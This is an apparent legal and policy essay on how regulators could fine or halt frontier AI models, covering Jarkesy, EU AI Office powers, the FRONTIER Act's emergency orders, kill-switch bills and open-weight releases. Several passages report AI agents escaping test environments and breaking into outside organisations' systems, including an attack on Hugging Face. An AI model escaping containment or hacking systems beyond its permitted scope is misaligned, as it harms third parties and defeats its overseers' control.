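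Companies caught publishing false accounts lose more from the damage to their reputations than from legal penalties. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 companies that faced federal enforcement over false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Fines and other legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company. The reputational loss, which the researchers estimated from the fall in share prices, was more than seven times as large. Customers, lenders and investors no longer trusted these companies and dealt with them on worse terms.

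An AI developer might not suffer the same loss of reputation if its model harmed people who weren't its customers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that polluters' market value fell by about the amount of their legal penalties. Most of a polluter's customers were not its victims, so they had little reason to leave. A small SEC fine for accounting fraud can be effective because the market adds a much larger penalty. If the same is true of AI as of pollution, a developer that endangers outsiders might lose only the fine.

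### Jarkesy and the right to a jury

For decades the SEC could bring a fraud case before a judge on its own staff instead of going to federal court. It did so with George Jarkesy, a hedge fund manager. The SEC found that he had misled investors, fined him and his firm $300,000, ordered the firm to repay $685,000 and barred him from parts of the industry.

In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Jarkesy had been entitled to a jury. The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in the kinds of civil case that English and early American common-law courts heard. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the SEC's claim closely resembled a common-law claim for fraud. More importantly, the fine was meant to punish and deter, not to repay victims, and historically only courts of law could impose such a penalty. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that Congress had given more than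 two dozen agencies the power to impose fines in their own proceedings.

The effect of *Jarkesy* on an AI regulator would depend on the violation. A fine for lying in a safety report closely resembles a fine for fraud, so a developer would have a strong claim to a jury. The right to a jury is less clear when the fine is for failing to run a required test. In *Atlas Roofing* (1977) the Supreme Court let a federal agency fine employers without a jury for breaking workplace safety rules, which had no close common-law equivalent. In *Jarkesy* the Court left that decision standing but read it narrowly.

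The FRONTIER Act avoids the problem by requiring the attorney general to sue for every fine in federal court, where the developer can ask for a jury. The jury would decide whether the developer had broken the law, and under an earlier Supreme Court decision the judge could then set the amount. The AI Kill Switch Act seems more open to challenge. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could charge the fines. If the department imposed them itself, a developer would probably make Jarkesy's argument, as brokerage firms already do against FINRA.

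A jury trial makes a fine fairer to the accused but slower. Federal civil cases often take years to reach trial, and a developer may have replaced the model several times by then. *Jarkesy* therefore makes it harder for an agency to punish a developer quickly. But it does little to delay an order to stop or repair a dangerous model, because courts have traditionally issued such orders without a jury.

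### The European Commission's powers

The EU has the strongest penalties now in force. Its rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them. It can:

1. Demand documents and information from the developer.
2. Evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that can extend to the source code.
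3. Tell the developer to comply with the rules or, where an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk.
4. Restrict the model's sale in the EU, or have the developer withdraw or recall it.
5. Fine a developer that breaks the rules deliberately or through negligence, gives false information, refuses access or ignores a demand under these powers.

The Commission must tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear the reply before it imposes a fine. There is no jury, but the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. This procedure suits an agency that wants to punish quickly, although a company with enough at stake can still spend years contesting the fine in court.

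On 4 December 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their AI agents got out of test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Euronews had reported in October that the Commission was asking the two companies how they tested and contained their models.

Anthropic and OpenAI have a possible defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. But that exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". They did not intend to test their agents on real companies, so a court might have to decide whether a test that reached real companies by accident counts. The exemption would also be harder to claim for a model already on sale. If Anthropic and OpenAI win on this point, the EU's largest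 fines will not apply to some of the worst incidents of 2026, and the Commission will have to rely on whatever duties apply to the released versions.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the bill lists, such as help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control.

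The single-incident requirement excludes some very large harms. If criminals used a model in 10,000 separate break-ins that cost $1 million each, the total damage would be $10 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. Officials could respond only if they treated the break-ins as one campaign.

"Imminent" is also broader than it sounds. The bill defines the phrase as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", so read literally, a present risk counts even if the disaster is not near. A model with a 1% chance of helping somebody start an epidemic within five years might qualify. The developer would reply that Congress must have meant something by "imminent", and the bill sets no minimum probability that could settle the argument.

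The Secretary would start with a provisional order and could then replace it with a final one:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary finding. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why the danger leaves no time.
2. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The Secretary must hold it and decide within 30 days of the request. Officials have to show the developer the information they relied on and prove that "adequate evidence" supports the order.
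3. The provisional order ends after 45 days at most. It ends sooner if seven days pass after the hearing decision without a final order.
4. If the Secretary makes a full written finding while the provisional order is still in force, a final order can replace it. This lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time.

If the developer waits until the tenth day to ask for a hearing and officials take the full 30 days, they have only five days left to issue a final order before the provisional one expires. They cannot issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different, much the same limit the Supreme Court put on the SEC's trading suspensions.

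"Adequate evidence" is a low standard of proof. The bill does not define the term, but federal contracting rules use it to mean information that supports a reasonable belief. A low standard makes sense for a short order against a grave danger, but it is harder to defend at the end of a hearing, when officials have had up to 40 days to gather more evidence.

A hearing officer chosen by the Secretary may conduct the hearing, so the department would be judging its own order. Courts could not review a provisional order until a final one had replaced it, except on a claim that the law itself is unconstitutional. A developer could lose up to 45 days of sales before any judge considered the evidence. Anthropic's models were off the market for 19 days in June 2026, and under this bill a restriction of that length could have begun and ended without court review. By comparison, the SEC can suspend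 trading without a hearing for up to ten business days.

The developer can challenge a final order in the federal trial court in Washington. The court must set a schedule within ten days, but the order stays in force unless the judge suspends it. The judge would decide whether the Secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably, rather than whether the decision was right, which strongly favours the government in a dispute over technical evidence. Under the bill, a developer that ignores the final order cannot challenge its validity when the government sues for the fine.

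Some terms protect the developer. The order must describe the danger and state what would end it, including any repair that would be enough. If the developer asks the Secretary to lift the order, the Secretary has 14 days to answer. The order can also cover only certain users, uses or means of access, so officials could switch off a model's hacking abilities and leave the rest on sale.

The bill would also make this procedure the only lawful way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could sue to block any restriction imposed for that reason outside the procedure. The provision is aimed at improvised restrictions like those of summer 2026, but officials could try to avoid it by giving another reason. For instance, it would not obviously cover an export restriction based on competition with China. The developer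 would then have to show that catastrophic risk was a substantial part of the real reason.

### Other ways to stop a model

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) identifies three serious bills on frontier AI now before Congress: Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act and Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so state fines would remain available alongside the federal ones.

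The MONITOR Act would go furthest, since developers would need approval before releasing a model. A regulator that grants approval can also refuse or withdraw it, so it has less need for a special emergency power over new models. Hashim and colleagues consider Trahan's bill the least prescriptive of the three.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". On its face, "immediate" is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending", because it suggests that the harm itself must be close. The sponsors promise due process, but their announcement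 gives no standard of proof, time limit or route to court. Whether officials can use the power will depend on those details. If they had to prove that a disaster was days away, they could rarely act on a laboratory test, because it shows what a model can do but not when somebody will use it.

Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran's AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to report incidents and build the means to shut down, slow or suspend their most powerful systems, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). The shutdown requirement is a useful addition to any stop order, because a company cannot obey an order to shut down a system it has lost control of. Lieu and Moran introduced the bill on 23 July, days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test and attacked Hugging Face.

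The Department of Homeland Security would issue the orders after consulting the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would write the rules on which companies, models and incidents the bill covers. The department ordering a shutdown would therefore also set much of the standard for it. Roll Call mentions loss of control as one emergency that would justify an order, but doesn't mention a time limit or special court procedure. Unless the bill provides these, a developer would have to challenge a shutdown under general administrative law, and the order might continue until a court or the department ended it.

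Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would keep a model available while officials tried to persuade a judge to halt it. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge in Washington could do so only if the model posed an imminent threat of death or severe injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The FRONTIER Act uses the same figures, with the main difference that it would let officials stop the model first and defend the order later.

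Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act. He says it might even make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, because the government already has improvised powers such as export controls. The criticism is fair if the judge's order is the only remedy and a hearing takes weeks. But American courts can issue a temporary restraining order within a day, and can do so without hearing the other side in a serious enough emergency. Such an order normally lasts no more than 14 days.

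Congress could combine the two approaches. Officials could stop a model at once for ten business days, as the SEC can with trading in a company's shares, and would then need a judge's permission to extend the stop. The developer would get an independent hearing within two weeks instead of waiting up to 45 days, and the public would be protected in the meantime. But a judge would have to assess difficult technical evidence very quickly, probably with help from an expert neither side had chosen.

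### Stopping a model after an open-weight release

All of these orders work best when the model runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can then cut off every user, as Anthropic did in June. After an open-weight release, switching off those computers would not affect copies that other people downloaded.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses the problem of copies. An emergency order would cover modified versions of the model, including those fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model. It would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone else who knew of the order and acted "in concert or participation" with them. That phrase might cover a website that kept distributing the model for the developer after receiving the order, but almost certainly not a stranger who had downloaded the parameters a month earlier and was working alone.

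Even if the law covered everyone with a copy, officials would still have to find them. Many would be abroad or anonymous, and a daily fine would do little to deter somebody the government cannot identify. An order could still slow the model's spread by requiring large websites to remove it and American cloud companies to refuse to run it. But like Thomas's registry, it would do little about a small model on a criminal's own computer.

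The AI Kill Switch Act might indirectly determine whether companies can release open-weight models. A developer that publishes a model's parameters can't shut down the copies other people run. If the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency applied the shutdown requirement to every copy, no company could lawfully publish the parameters of a covered model. If the agency applied it only to copies on the developer's own systems, the developer could publish the parameters and still comply, but other copies could keep running after a shutdown. Congress should make this choice itself, because it affects researchers and small companies that depend on open models as well as the developers.

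An order issued before a model's parameters are published can be much milder. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular "means or channels of access", so an order could stop the developer from publishing the parameters but still let it sell access through its own servers. If officials later found the danger smaller than they had feared, they could lift the restriction, and the developer could still publish after the delay.
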